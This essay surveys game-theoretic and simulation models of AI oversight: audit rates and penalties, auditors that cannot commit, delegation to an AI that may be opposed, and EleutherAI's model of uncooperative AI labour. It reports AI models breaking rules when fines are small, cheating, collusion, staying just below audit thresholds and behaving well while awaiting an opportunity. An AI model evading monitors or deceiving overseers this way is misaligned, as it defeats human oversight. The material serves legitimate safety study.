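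A heavier penalty would also help this office. Das and colleagues prove that an overseer who can commit never does worse with a larger penalty, because it can cut the audit rate in proportion and leave the agents' incentives unchanged. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the threshold audit rate from 0.25 to 0.125 and raises the office's value from nearly 1.875 to nearly 1.94.

### A fixed number of audits

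Many overseers have a fixed number of reviewers, so the share of claims they can audit falls as the number of claims rises. Suppose the benefits office can do one audit for every six applicants. If everyone is honest, half of the applicants claim the larger payment, so the office can check a third of those claims, and applicants do better by being honest. If everyone lies, all of them claim it, so the same audits cover only a sixth of the claims and applicants do better by lying. Universal honesty can therefore persist, and so can universal lying.

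Das and colleagues show that this danger remains, whatever rule the office uses, until it can audit more than one applicant in four. Once everyone is honest, it needs to audit only slightly more than one in eight. The spare capacity keeps honesty worthwhile if many agents start lying at once. That could easily happen with AI, since thousands of copies of one model may change their behaviour together after an update.

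The office may also not know how many applicants are entitled to each payment. For this case, Das and colleagues give a learning algorithm that tries rules from a short list and favours those that have done well. With a hundred times as many rounds, its average shortfall from the best fixed rule is a tenth as large. But the algorithm still treats the payments and penalties as known, so it would not detect the extra 0.1. It also halves its distance from the line every round, whereas an office that is unsure where the line is should move away from it.

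### Agents who gain different amounts

The value jumps at the line because all the applicants who might lie have the same gain. If their gains differ, each has a separate line, and a small error changes the behaviour of only some of them. The table repeats the example with gains spread evenly around the average. The office believes the average gain is 1.0, but it is actually 1.1. With no spread, the office uses the earlier rate of 0.26, and in the other rows it sets the lowest rate it expects to deter everyone.

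| Spread of gains | Planned rate | Expected value | Actual value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 1.87 | 0.26 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 either way | 0.30 | 1.85 | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 either way | 0.375 | 1.81 | 1.67 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, a quarter of the applicants entitled to the small payment still lie, and in the last row only a tenth do. This protection requires more audits, because the office has to deter the people with the most to gain.

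Some cheating can remain under the best audit policy, so its presence doesn't show that the audits have failed. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, agents differ in how much they lose when caught. The overseer gains $v$ for each agent it deters from cheating, but spends more as it raises the audit rate. The best rate deters the agents with the most to lose, and any higher rate would deter too few others to justify the extra spending.

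They also bound the regret from misestimating the population. If the estimated share of agents with losses below any given level is never off by more than $d$, the regret is at most $2vd$. A small error in the estimated losses shifts these shares by a few percentage points when the agents' losses are widely spread, but when the agents are identical it can shift a share from 0 to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

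An overseer can learn the right audit rate by trying several, but how fast it learns depends on how the gains from cheating are distributed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ if the gains are spread smoothly and large gains are no more common than small ones. If the gains cluster at many separate values, regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, because each cluster creates a jump that the overseer has to find. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, total regret is about 1,000 in the smooth case and 10,000 in the clustered case.

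These results assume that new agents arrive each round. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti warn that agents who expect to return could cheat less at first to mislead the overseer about how often it needs to audit. Copies of one AI model may also be more like identical applicants than a varied group, so an overseer of AI should not rely on differences between agents to soften the jump.

### An auditor who cannot commit

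Suppose the benefits office audits 26% of the larger claims and everyone is honest. The audits now find nothing, and each one costs 1. An official free to decide day by day would stop auditing, and the applicants would soon start lying again. The calculations so far avoid this problem because they assume the office keeps to its announced rate.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study what happens without that assumption. One AI model, the solver, produces answers and another, the auditor, decides whether to check them. The solver gets an extra reward $\Omega$ from misbehaving, for instance because training has favoured answers that sound right over admissions of ignorance. If an audit catches it, it loses $F$. With an audit probability of $p$, misbehaving changes the solver's expected reward by

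$$\Omega - pF.$$

The auditor earns $R$ for catching misbehaviour, loses $f$ for auditing a good answer, and pays $c$ for every audit. If a fraction $a$ of the answers is good, the expected reward from an audit is

$$(1-a)R - af - c.$$

Neither side can settle on always doing one thing. If the solver always behaves, audits are a waste and the auditor stops. If the auditor stops, the solver misbehaves, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is one where both randomize, and a player randomizes only when indifferent between its options. Setting both expressions to zero gives

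$$p^*=\frac{\Omega}{F},\qquad a^*=\frac{R-c}{R+f}.$$

The fine $F$ affects only the audit rate. A heavier fine makes the solver indifferent at a lower audit rate, so the auditor audits less. The share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, because it must leave the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing. In the table, $\Omega$ and $c$ are 1 and $f$ is 0.

| Rewards | Audit rate | Misbehaviour | Misbehaviour that nobody catches |
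|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 4, reward of 4 for a catch | 25% | 25% | 18.8% |
| Fine raised to 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 21.9% |
| Reward for a catch raised to 10 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |

When the overseer cannot commit to an audit rule, doubling the fine leaves misbehaviour at 25%, and more of it goes undetected. The same change helps an overseer who can commit. An overseer who doubts that it will keep its commitment does better to reward the auditor for catching misbehaviour.

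The result predates AI and is known as the paradox of penalties. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to it more than the formula predicts. The formula may also describe AI models poorly, because models in training change their behaviour gradually and, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, may circle around the equilibrium without ever reaching it. An "incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

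### Searching over rewards by trial

Agarwal and colleagues tried several sets of rewards in training instead of computing the best set, because nobody knows how two models will respond to a given set. The solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or stayed silent.

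The overseer's scale gave 1 for a correct program with no false alarm, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that got through. A controller chose one of eight reward tables, trained the solver and then the auditor under it, and used the overseer's scale only to score the trained pair on new tasks. It repeated this 80 times, favouring tables that had scored well but still trying the others.

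Over the run, the share of all samples that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With a single reward table, the share ended at about 60%, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2%. The solver improved partly by declining more tasks, and it tended to decline ones it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt the tasks it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks.

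Under one of the fixed reward tables, the auditor nearly stopped reporting bugs, staying silent on 99.7% of programs in a check partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the effect the theory predicts, in which audits fade once correct programs become common. The result fits that prediction only loosely, because about 60% of the samples on new tasks were still wrong at the end. A simpler explanation is that the table set no penalty for silence about a buggy program, but a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test.

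It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Choosing tables at random might have worked as well, but the comparisons don't include that. Each method had only one training run.

On harder programming problems from another source, the trained solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with one simple fixed table. But the trained solver scored worse on the overseer's scale because it declined so many tasks. The search had found rewards that suited the original tasks, which is a milder version of the problem a planner has when its simulator is misspecified.

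### Keeping the auditor at work

An overseer can make up for a lack of commitment by giving the job to a separate auditor with its own rewards, but the auditor may collude with the system it checks. To deter this, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a more reliable judge, such as a person, review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The auditor incurs a penalty if the random review finds something it missed. They compare this to an older idea in economics, in which an employer tests a monitor by occasionally arranging a violation.

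Random review mainly keeps the auditor working, and may be too rare to deter the solver by itself. Suppose the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and condemns 90% of the bad answers it reviews and 10% of the good ones. As before, misbehaving gains the solver 1 and the fine is 4. If the auditor never flags anything, a bad answer is only 4 percentage points more likely to be fined than a good one, so the expected loss from misbehaving is 0.16, far less than the gain. If the auditor flags half of the bad answers and a tenth of the good ones, the difference rises to about 46 points and the expected loss to 1.83, which is enough to deter the solver.

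Committing to an audit rate can be easier with software than with officials. If a program randomly selects which actions to audit and nobody can turn it off unnoticed, the audit rate does not depend on whether recent audits found anything. The overseer still has to resist lowering the rate after audits have found nothing for a long time.

### The audit rate that agents believe in

Agents can respond only to the audit rate they expect. If the benefits office audits 30% of the larger claims but applicants think it audits 20%, they all lie, and the office gets a value of 0.30 instead of 1.85. When applicants overestimate the rate, the office benefits until they notice how rarely it audits. For example, if it audits 5% but they think it audits 26%, they are all honest and the value is 1.975.

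Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that agents never overestimate a concealed audit rate. Under that assumption, hiding the rate can only weaken deterrence for the same spending. Publishing the rate works only if agents believe it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers contracts that fix payments in advance but not inspections. Under such contracts, an announced inspection probability is believable only if the overseer would still want to inspect at that rate when the time comes.

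Agents also learn from the audits they see. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm does not know whether its inspector is working properly or lacks capacity, and it infers this from whether audits happen. Suppose a working inspector audits in 30% of periods and one that lacks capacity audits in 5%, and the firm starts out 90% sure that its inspector is working. The firm then expects an audit with probability 27.5%, which deters it if it cheats only when that probability is below 25%. After three periods without an audit, its estimate of the probability falls to 24.6% and it starts to cheat. A working inspector leaves three periods in a row unaudited about a third of the time, so deterrence can fail even when the inspector is working properly.

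An AI model that doesn't remember earlier sessions can't use them to estimate how often it is audited, so its expectations come from its training and from whatever its instructions or surroundings reveal. If an overseer raises the audit rate without changing any of these, the audits will catch more misbehaviour but may not deter any.

### What models do when told about enforcement

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether AI models respond to stated enforcement as the theory predicts. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified one charged \$5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one \$2,800. In some runs, the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was \$2,400, the same as the price difference, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average.

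In some settings that the researchers used as a ceiling, the rule was strictly worded and no fine was mentioned. Ten of the twelve models followed the rule every time in these settings, and the other two followed it at least 83% of the time.

Mentioning the small, unlikely fine lowered compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five other models stayed at 100%.

A simulator in which more enforcement always means more compliance would wrongly predict how some of these models respond to stricter enforcement. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The models may also assume that breaking a law has serious consequences when they are told only that the law requires something, and so become more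 willing to break it when they learn that the fine is small.

Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would break the rule, so an overseer has to test each one. The violations were easy to see, because in 96% of more than 6,000 cases the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it.

Other experiments have found weak or uneven responses to signs of monitoring:

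- In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a "guardian" cue (in criminology, a guardian is someone whose presence discourages an offence) reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% of episodes to 75%. It made no clear difference to a DeepSeek model or a Qwen model. This analysis was not part of the registered plan.
- *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion, but only slightly. In one condition, telling an agent that someone would monitor its thoughts led to significantly more collusion.
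- *CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Agents that voiced a suspicion that the task was testing their honesty cheated no less than the others. Such suspicions may be more common in the tasks that make cheating easiest, which could hide a real effect.

These results describe how a model responds to information it is given, but training can change that response. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that reinforcement learning can widen the difference between a model's monitored and unmonitored behaviour.

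*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested audits as part of training. Its small models learned from an imperfect reward model, which could give high scores to answers that weren't good. An audit replaced this score with a more reliable one and fined the model if the original score had been much too high. The paper varied the audit rate and the fine together so that the expected fine stayed the same. In the benefits example, that would leave deterrence unchanged.

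In training, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% while cutting fines to a tenth of their size increased the trained model's win rate, as scored by AI judges, by about 4 percentage points. The rare audits were barely better than none. One likely reason is that each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% rate reached only about ten of them and gave a much noisier signal than a 20% rate.

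Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that one reward model scored much higher than another did. For the same number of audits, this worked no better than choosing answers at random. Unlike random auditing, it also gave the model a threshold to stay under. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, which Wang and colleagues treat as a first sign of evasion.

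## Delegating decisions to an AI whose aims are unknown

The benefits office had to know what applicants would gain by lying, and a small error in that figure could destroy most of the value it was protecting. An overseer who can't estimate such a figure for an AI can still limit what the AI can do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) works out which limits to set when a designer knows only that the AI either shares the designer's objective or opposes it. The designer has no simulator of the AI's behaviour and judges each policy by its best and worst possible results.

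### Choosing whom to treat

The main example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Each success counts as 1, each harmful treatment as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. The designer sorts patients into groups, such as age groups, and knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which patients. An AI may be able to identify them from scans, genetic data or doctors' notes. For an overseer, the treatment could be any risky action, such as accepting an AI agent's code change, and the groups could be kinds of code change.

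The designer has two tools. The first is a treatment rate for each group, which fixes how many patients receive the treatment and leaves the AI to choose them. The second is the data the AI receives, which the designer selects so that the chance that treatment would help a patient stays between a floor and a ceiling, whatever the patient's record contains.

In the best case, the AI is aligned (it shares the designer's objective) and the data are as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is opposed and the data are just as useful for doing harm. Fudenberg and Liang's frontier consists of the policies that cannot do better in one case without doing worse in the other. A designer picks a point on it by weighting the worst case by $\eta$ and the best case by $1-\eta$.

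### Why each gain has an equal cost

In one example, a treatment would help 40 of 90 patients. Without an AI, the best policy is to treat nobody, because treating everyone would score −10. If an AI sees all the data and must treat exactly 40 patients, an aligned AI treats the 40 who benefit and scores 40, while an opposed AI treats 40 of the other 50 and scores −40. Lowering the required number to 20 changes the scores to 20 and −20. Raising it to 50 makes both scores worse, at 30 and −50.

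The tradeoff is the same when most patients benefit. If the treatment would help 70 patients out of 100 and harm the other 30, treating everyone scores 40. An AI that must treat exactly 70 scores 70 if it is aligned. If it is opposed, it scores 10, because it treats all 30 who would be harmed but must also treat 40 who benefit. Compared with treating everyone, the designer could gain 30 or lose 30 by delegating. A cap of 70 would protect the designer much less than a fixed number, because an opposed AI could treat only the 30 who would be harmed and score −30.

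The same data identify both the people who would benefit from treatment and those who would not, and the treatment rate only determines how many choices the AI makes. A designer should therefore rely on the AI fully if $\eta$ is below one half and not at all if it is above.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) finds the same threshold for an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise might say anything. If a question has two possible answers and the adviser is truthful half the time, the advice is worthless when the adviser gives the wrong answer the other half. With more possible answers, the adviser has to spread the lies over all the wrong ones to hide the truth, so the advice can be worth having at a much lower probability of truthfulness. With ten possible answers, any probability above one in ten is enough in some cases.

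The one-for-one trade also assumes that success and harm are equally large. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 40 are harmful. A good action is worth 1, a harmful one −200 and a blocked one 0, so allowing everything scores 1,960. If a second AI monitors the agent and must block exactly 40 actions, it raises the score by 8,000 if it blocks the harmful ones and lowers it by only 40 if it blocks good ones instead. An overseer can therefore gain a lot from a monitor whose aims are unknown, provided that the monitor can only block actions and the overseer does not remove other safeguards because of it.

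### Telling the AI less

Changing what the AI is told can improve the trade-off between the best and worst cases even when the stakes are equal. In the group of 90, suppose the designer can guarantee that no record lowers a patient's chance of benefiting below one third. At best, the data identify 15 patients who are certain to benefit and leave 75 who look alike, of whom 25 would benefit. The designer has the AI treat exactly 15 patients. An aligned AI picks the 15 who are certain to benefit and scores 15. An opposed AI picks 15 of the others, helps 5, harms 10 and scores −5. The designer therefore gains three units in the best case for each unit lost in the worst.

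In general, let $p$ be the share of the group that would benefit, $\underline\tau$ the floor and $\bar\tau$ the ceiling. The largest share of patients who can be at the ceiling is

$$r^*=\frac{p-\underline\tau}{\bar\tau-\underline\tau},$$

and a designer who relies on the AI treats exactly this share. When $p$ is below one half, the ceiling should be 1, and the weighted score is

$$(1-\eta)\,r^*-\eta\,r^*(1-2\underline\tau)=\frac{p-\underline\tau}{1-\underline\tau}-2\eta\,(p-\underline\tau).$$

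Setting the derivative to zero gives the best floor, $\underline\tau=1-\sqrt{(1-p)/2\eta}$. If the formula gives a negative number, the floor is zero, and if it gives more than $p$, the designer should not rely on the AI. For the 90 patients, the best policies are these:

| Weight on the worst case | Floor | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
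| 0.40 | 1/6 | 30 | 30 | −20 |
| 0.625 | 1/3 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| 0.90 or more | no reliance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower limit rises with caution, but the upper limit stays at 1. In this group the default is to treat nobody, so an aligned AI only needs to find people who would clearly benefit. Data that identify people who would clearly be harmed are mainly useful to an opposed AI looking for people to harm. When most of a group would benefit, the default is to treat everyone and the rule reverses, so the AI may see any data that identify people to leave out, except data that identify those who would lose most by being left out.

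A cautious designer relies on the AI only in groups where the decision is close. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas give the following cutoffs for their three age groups.

| Age | Share who would benefit | AI sees everything if $\eta$ is below | AI has no say if $\eta$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The floor can't be higher than the group's average. In the oldest group it is at most 10%, so a treatment chosen by an opposed AI can lose 0.8 on average, compared with a gain of 1 when an aligned AI chooses. In the youngest group the floor can approach 44%, which cuts the loss to about 0.11.

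### What the designer still has to know

The treatment rate is the easier limit to enforce because the designer can check it by counting. Limiting the rate also removes one way for the AI to do harm. If the designer instead had the AI report each patient's chance of success and treated everyone above 50%, an opposed AI could get all 50 of the wrong patients treated.

The floor is harder to guarantee because the designer has to be sure that no pattern in the data reveals more than the floor allows, even though AI systems can find patterns that people can't check. If the floor of one third is wrong and the data do show who would be harmed, an opposed AI harms all 15 patients it treats and scores −15 instead of −5. Fudenberg and Liang treat the floor and ceiling as free choices and leave open how to derive them from real data.

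Randomly scrambling patient records would guarantee a minimum chance of benefit, but it makes the trade worse. Suppose a program has a three-quarters chance of replacing each patient's record with that of a random patient from the same group. Every patient's chance of benefiting, given the record the AI sees, is then at least one third, but the maximum chance falls to 7/12. An AI that must treat 40 patients now gains 6.7 if it is aligned and loses 13.3 if it is opposed, which is worse than one for one. The same happens at any level of scrambling, unless exactly half the group would benefit. To raise the minimum without lowering the maximum, the designer needs to know which data reveal harm.

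The designer can withhold such data and still protect patients from risks that doctors already understand. If an allergy makes the treatment harmful, the designer can put allergic patients in a separate group with a treatment rate of zero, so the AI never chooses among them.

The designer also needs a basis for choosing the weight $\eta$. In the first version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (2025), the design depended on the designer's beliefs about the AI's reliability. The 2026 version replaces those beliefs with a preference between the two cases, but a designer with no view on whether the AI is aligned will find it hard to defend a weight of 0.4 over 0.6. The model also leaves out human review. Where the designer does not rely on the AI, everyone in the group gets the same decision.

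### An AI that errs without opposing anyone

Fudenberg and Liang do not consider systems that simply make mistakes. Their worst case covers such a system, since its mistakes can't do more harm than an opponent with the same data and treatment rate could. But the limits may be far too strict for it. Suppose an AI picks the right patients in half of all batches of 90 and picks at random in the rest. With all the data and 40 patients to treat, it scores about 18 per batch on average, compared with about 7 under the policy with a floor of one third.

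Inconsistent errors seem to be common. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on the same tasks many times and separated consistent errors from inconsistent ones. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. These tests can't rule out opposed aims, though, because a model could answer test questions honestly and behave differently when more is at stake.

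An AI may also share the designer's aim but lean towards one action. An AI that likes treating people might treat all 90 patients and score −10. If it must treat exactly 40, it has no reason to choose badly, so it picks the right 40 and scores 40. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) proves that fixed quotas minimize the largest possible regret in a related problem, where an expert shares the decision-maker's aim but has an unknown liking for some actions. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) gives the example of a school that fixes how many students get each grade, so that strict and lenient teachers rank their students the same way. A quota alone therefore works well against a lean towards one action, but an AI with the opposite aim would rank the patients in reverse.

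Setting a quota well requires knowing how many cases of each kind to expect. If the treatment would help 60 of the next 90 patients, even an aligned AI with a quota of 40 must leave 20 of those 60 untreated. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement but assumes that the designer knows the size of the agent's bias, or at least an upper limit on it. Its example is a local manager who always wants to invest more than headquarters would. The best rule allows a low default investment, forbids amounts just above it, and sometimes permits a range of larger amounts whose limits are drawn at random. If the manager's bias is half the width of the range of investments headquarters might want, this rule has a worst-case expected squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed rule.

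### What it costs to ignore evidence

Suppose good evidence puts the chance that the AI is opposed at 10%. If an aligned AI does as well as the data allow and an opposed one does as badly as they allow, giving the AI all the data and 40 patients to treat scores 32 on average. A designer who ignores the evidence and keeps a weight of 0.625 on the worst case treats 15 patients and scores 13, a regret of 19.

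Full reliance stays the best policy until the chance of opposition reaches about 28%, so the estimate of 10% could be too low by a factor of 2.7 without changing the decision. The typical error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 was smaller than that, but those forecasts were of how often a model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in one reply in a thousand does not have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being opposed. The designer needs the frequency of misbehavior if the AI behaves the same way under every policy, but an opposed AI that is waiting for a better opportunity could have no record of misbehavior.

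Even then, watching results can help. Suppose the designer starts with 15 patients, moves to full reliance after one good batch, and stops using the AI after the first bad one. If an opposed AI behaves well for one batch and then causes harm, the designer ends with 15 − 40 = −25. If it waits one more batch, the total is +15, and each further batch it waits adds 40. The designer therefore gains overall unless the AI causes harm almost at once, provided that results arrive before the next batch and the harm from any single batch is limited. Fudenberg and Liang's designer decides only once, and they leave learning over time to future work.

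Fixed limits make more sense when an AI is new and has no record, when nobody could undo the harm, or when failures would come to light too late. When decisions are frequent, mistakes are small and results arrive quickly, planning with even a rough model of the AI's behaviour usually works better than assuming the worst. An overseer can also use different methods for different decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds can be rational even with moderate misalignment.

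A pilot in Utah uses both fixed limits and evidence to decide which prescriptions an AI from the company Doctronic may renew on its own. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), the AI may renew 190 common medicines but no pain-management drugs, ADHD drugs or injectables. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class before the AI renews that class on its own. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted.

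The early evidence shows why the reviews were needed. Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the pilot's first five months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks were different and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. But a planner who had used the 99.2% figure to staff the reviews would have expected less than a tenth of the disagreements that occurred.

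Reviews can't replace the list of excluded drugs, which limits how much harm dangerous errors could do. If doctors found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

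## EleutherAI's model of oversight across AI development

Fudenberg and Liang's designer sets limits for one AI system at one time. An overseer may also have to decide how much to spend on oversight over several years, while AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Nobody can test such a spending plan in a trial. In the 2026 post *Dynamical models of AI governability*, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a simulator of this process and drew policy advice from the results. The post also lists the simulator's faults at length, so readers can check how much the advice depends on them.

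### Two kinds of AI labour

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a mature later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to produce successors that also misbehave. All other labour is cooperative. A system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative pool.

Uncooperative labour reproduces itself. People and cooperative AI also produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Before any fixes, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

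$$G = k_c q_c + k_h q_h + k_u q_u .$$

Here $q_u$ and $q_c$ are the uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour, which add up to 1, and $q_h$ is human labour relative to AI labour. The leakage rates $k_c$ and $k_h$ are both 0.062 in the central estimate, so about 6% of the work of cooperative AI and people goes wrong. The rate $k_u$ compares how well uncooperative and cooperative labour reproduce, and its central estimate is 1, which means they reproduce equally well.

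Developers fix a fraction $O_{\text{fix}}$ of $G$. They throw away a share $\delta=0.7$ of the work they intercept and turn the rest to cooperative use, so total new labour is $F=q_c+q_h+k_uq_u-\delta\,O_{\text{fix}}\,G$. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new labour:

$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{(1-O_{\text{fix}})\,G}{F}-q_u\right).$$

The prime means change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month, and $\gamma=1.75$ sets how fast new systems replace old ones. If AI progress is faster, the share therefore reaches the same final value sooner.

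Developers can fix only what they have found. The model has them building up detection methods, while uncooperative labour works on evasion and growing automation adds new things to check. Once human labour has become negligible and these stocks have settled, the shares of misbehaviour that developers have observed and fixed are

$$O_{\text{obs}}=\frac{q_c}{q_c+cF+aq_u},\qquad O_{\text{fix}}=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,O_{\text{obs}} .$$

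The constant $c$, about 1, measures how fast automation makes checking harder. With $a=2$, a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as productive at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring. The fix rate $\rho=1.27$ means developers have fixed 56% of what they have observed.

### Why the share settles near 25%

EleutherAI starts the model with an uncooperative share of 5% and five times as much human labour as AI labour. The post treats any share above 10% as high risk. On the central estimates, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour catches up with human labour, and eventually settles near 25%.

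A short calculation confirms the 25%. At that share, developers observe about 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed 19%. New uncooperative labour before fixes is $0.062\times0.75+0.25=0.2965$. Fixes reduce it to 0.240, which is 25% of the total of 0.96.

The balance is weak. At a share of 20%, the uncooperative pool would get 20.6% of new labour, and at 30% it would get 29.6%. A small change in the inputs therefore moves the balance a long way. If uncooperative labour reproduced 5% better than cooperative labour, it would take over completely.

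EleutherAI finds that the share would fall below 10% if leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative labour reproduced about 30% less well, if monitoring tripled, or if known problems were fixed six times as fast. Even instant fixes would only bring the share down to about 8%, because developers would still miss much of the misbehaviour.

The first two would result from good luck rather than policy, and the second is unlikely under the post's assumptions. A 30% disadvantage means $k_u=0.7$, which is below the range of 0.85 to 1.35 used in the post's random simulations.

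### How much safety spending the model recommends

The post concludes that safety is underfunded and suggests roughly a threefold increase in funding. The table shows how this figure depends on leakage, with all other inputs at their central values.

| Leakage from cooperative AI | Long-run uncooperative share | Monitoring needed to stay under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1.5% | No increase |
| 0.031 | 9.5% | No increase |
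| 0.062 | 25% | 3 times as much |
| 0.083 | 100% | 6 times as much |
| 0.10 | 100% | 13 times as much |
| 0.13 or more | 100% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, developers could observe all misbehaviour and still have too much of it waiting for a fix, so they would have to speed up the fixes as well. In the distribution that EleutherAI samples from, more than a third of the leakage rates are low enough to need no extra monitoring, and nearly a third are too high for any amount of monitoring to be enough. A planner who prepared for the worst case in the whole range would find no level of monitoring that guaranteed safety.

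The first row matters most because it describes a structural fault in the model. In the model, all misbehaviour spreads to successors. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, leakage is a tenth of the estimate and no crisis occurs.

The recommended increase also depends on the 10% line, which EleutherAI calls somewhat arbitrary. A line at 15% would require only 1.6 times as much monitoring, and one at 7% nearly seven times as much.

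The recommendation to increase monitoring is more robust than the recommended amount. At a leakage of 0.083, tripling the monitoring holds the uncooperative share to about 14%, whereas without the increase uncooperative labour takes over. But the model could hardly have favoured less monitoring, because monitoring in it has no downside. Monitors never flag cooperative work by mistake, and the labour used for monitoring is not subtracted from the labour that builds AI. EleutherAI acknowledges that the model is poorly suited to estimating the downsides of control.

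The model also assumes that uncooperative AI doesn't respond to increased monitoring. Fish vendors in Chile learned to hide their fish from inspectors, but in the model, tripling the monitoring doesn't change the effort spent on evasion per unit of uncooperative labour. If that effort also tripled, the share would settle at about 12% instead of just under 10%. This difference is fairly small, but it reflects only one kind of response. An AI that misbehaved only where monitors can't see would cause a larger error in the forecast.

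### What observed misbehaviour cannot reveal

Audits measure only the product of two unknowns, the true rate of misbehaviour and the share that monitors catch. EleutherAI puts today's observed rate at 2.5%, based on OpenAI's monitoring of deception in real traffic and Google DeepMind's simulated tests for sabotage. In experiments, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of agents that hid a side task. Dividing 2.5% by the central estimate of 50% gives a true rate of 5%, which EleutherAI assumes is roughly stable when it calculates leakage.

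Other catch rates in that range fit the same observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% but lead to very different outcomes. If monitors catch 90% of misbehaviour, and would keep doing so while it stayed rare, the true rate is 2.8%, leakage is about 0.05 and the uncooperative share settles at about 6%. If they catch 30%, the true rate is 8.3%, leakage is nearly 0.09 and uncooperative labour takes over.

More data of the same kind may not settle the matter, because different conditions can produce the same observed rate. Suppose leakage is 0.031 and monitors would catch half of all misbehaviour when it is rare. The uncooperative share settles at 9.5%, and monitors catch 43% of it, so the observed rate is about 4.1%. If leakage is instead 0.027 and monitors would catch only 27% of misbehaviour when it is rare, the share settles at 20%, monitors catch about a fifth of it, and the observed rate is again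 about 4.1%.

EleutherAI found the same problem in hundreds of simulated futures with randomly drawn inputs. For every safe path, there was an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour rate stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's rate indefinitely. Two points is a large gap when today's observed rate is only 2.5%, and better measurement could separate some of these pairs. But audits of real systems also have errors, and the example above shows that an exact match is possible in the long run.

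The observed rate of misbehaviour still helps somewhat in predicting whether a simulated future ends safely, as about 35% did overall. When AI labour equalled human labour, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today in only about a fifth of the futures. Of those, 60% ended safely, compared with 29% of the others. The same test gave 79% and 22% when AI labour was five times human labour. Waiting for this clearer result takes about a year at the assumed growth rate. However, among the futures where the uncooperative share rose above 20%, the fastest quarter passed that level within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

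All these percentages depend on the ranges from which EleutherAI drew the inputs, so the 35% is not an estimate of humanity's chances. That figure fell to between 20% and 29% when leakage and reproduction fluctuated over time.

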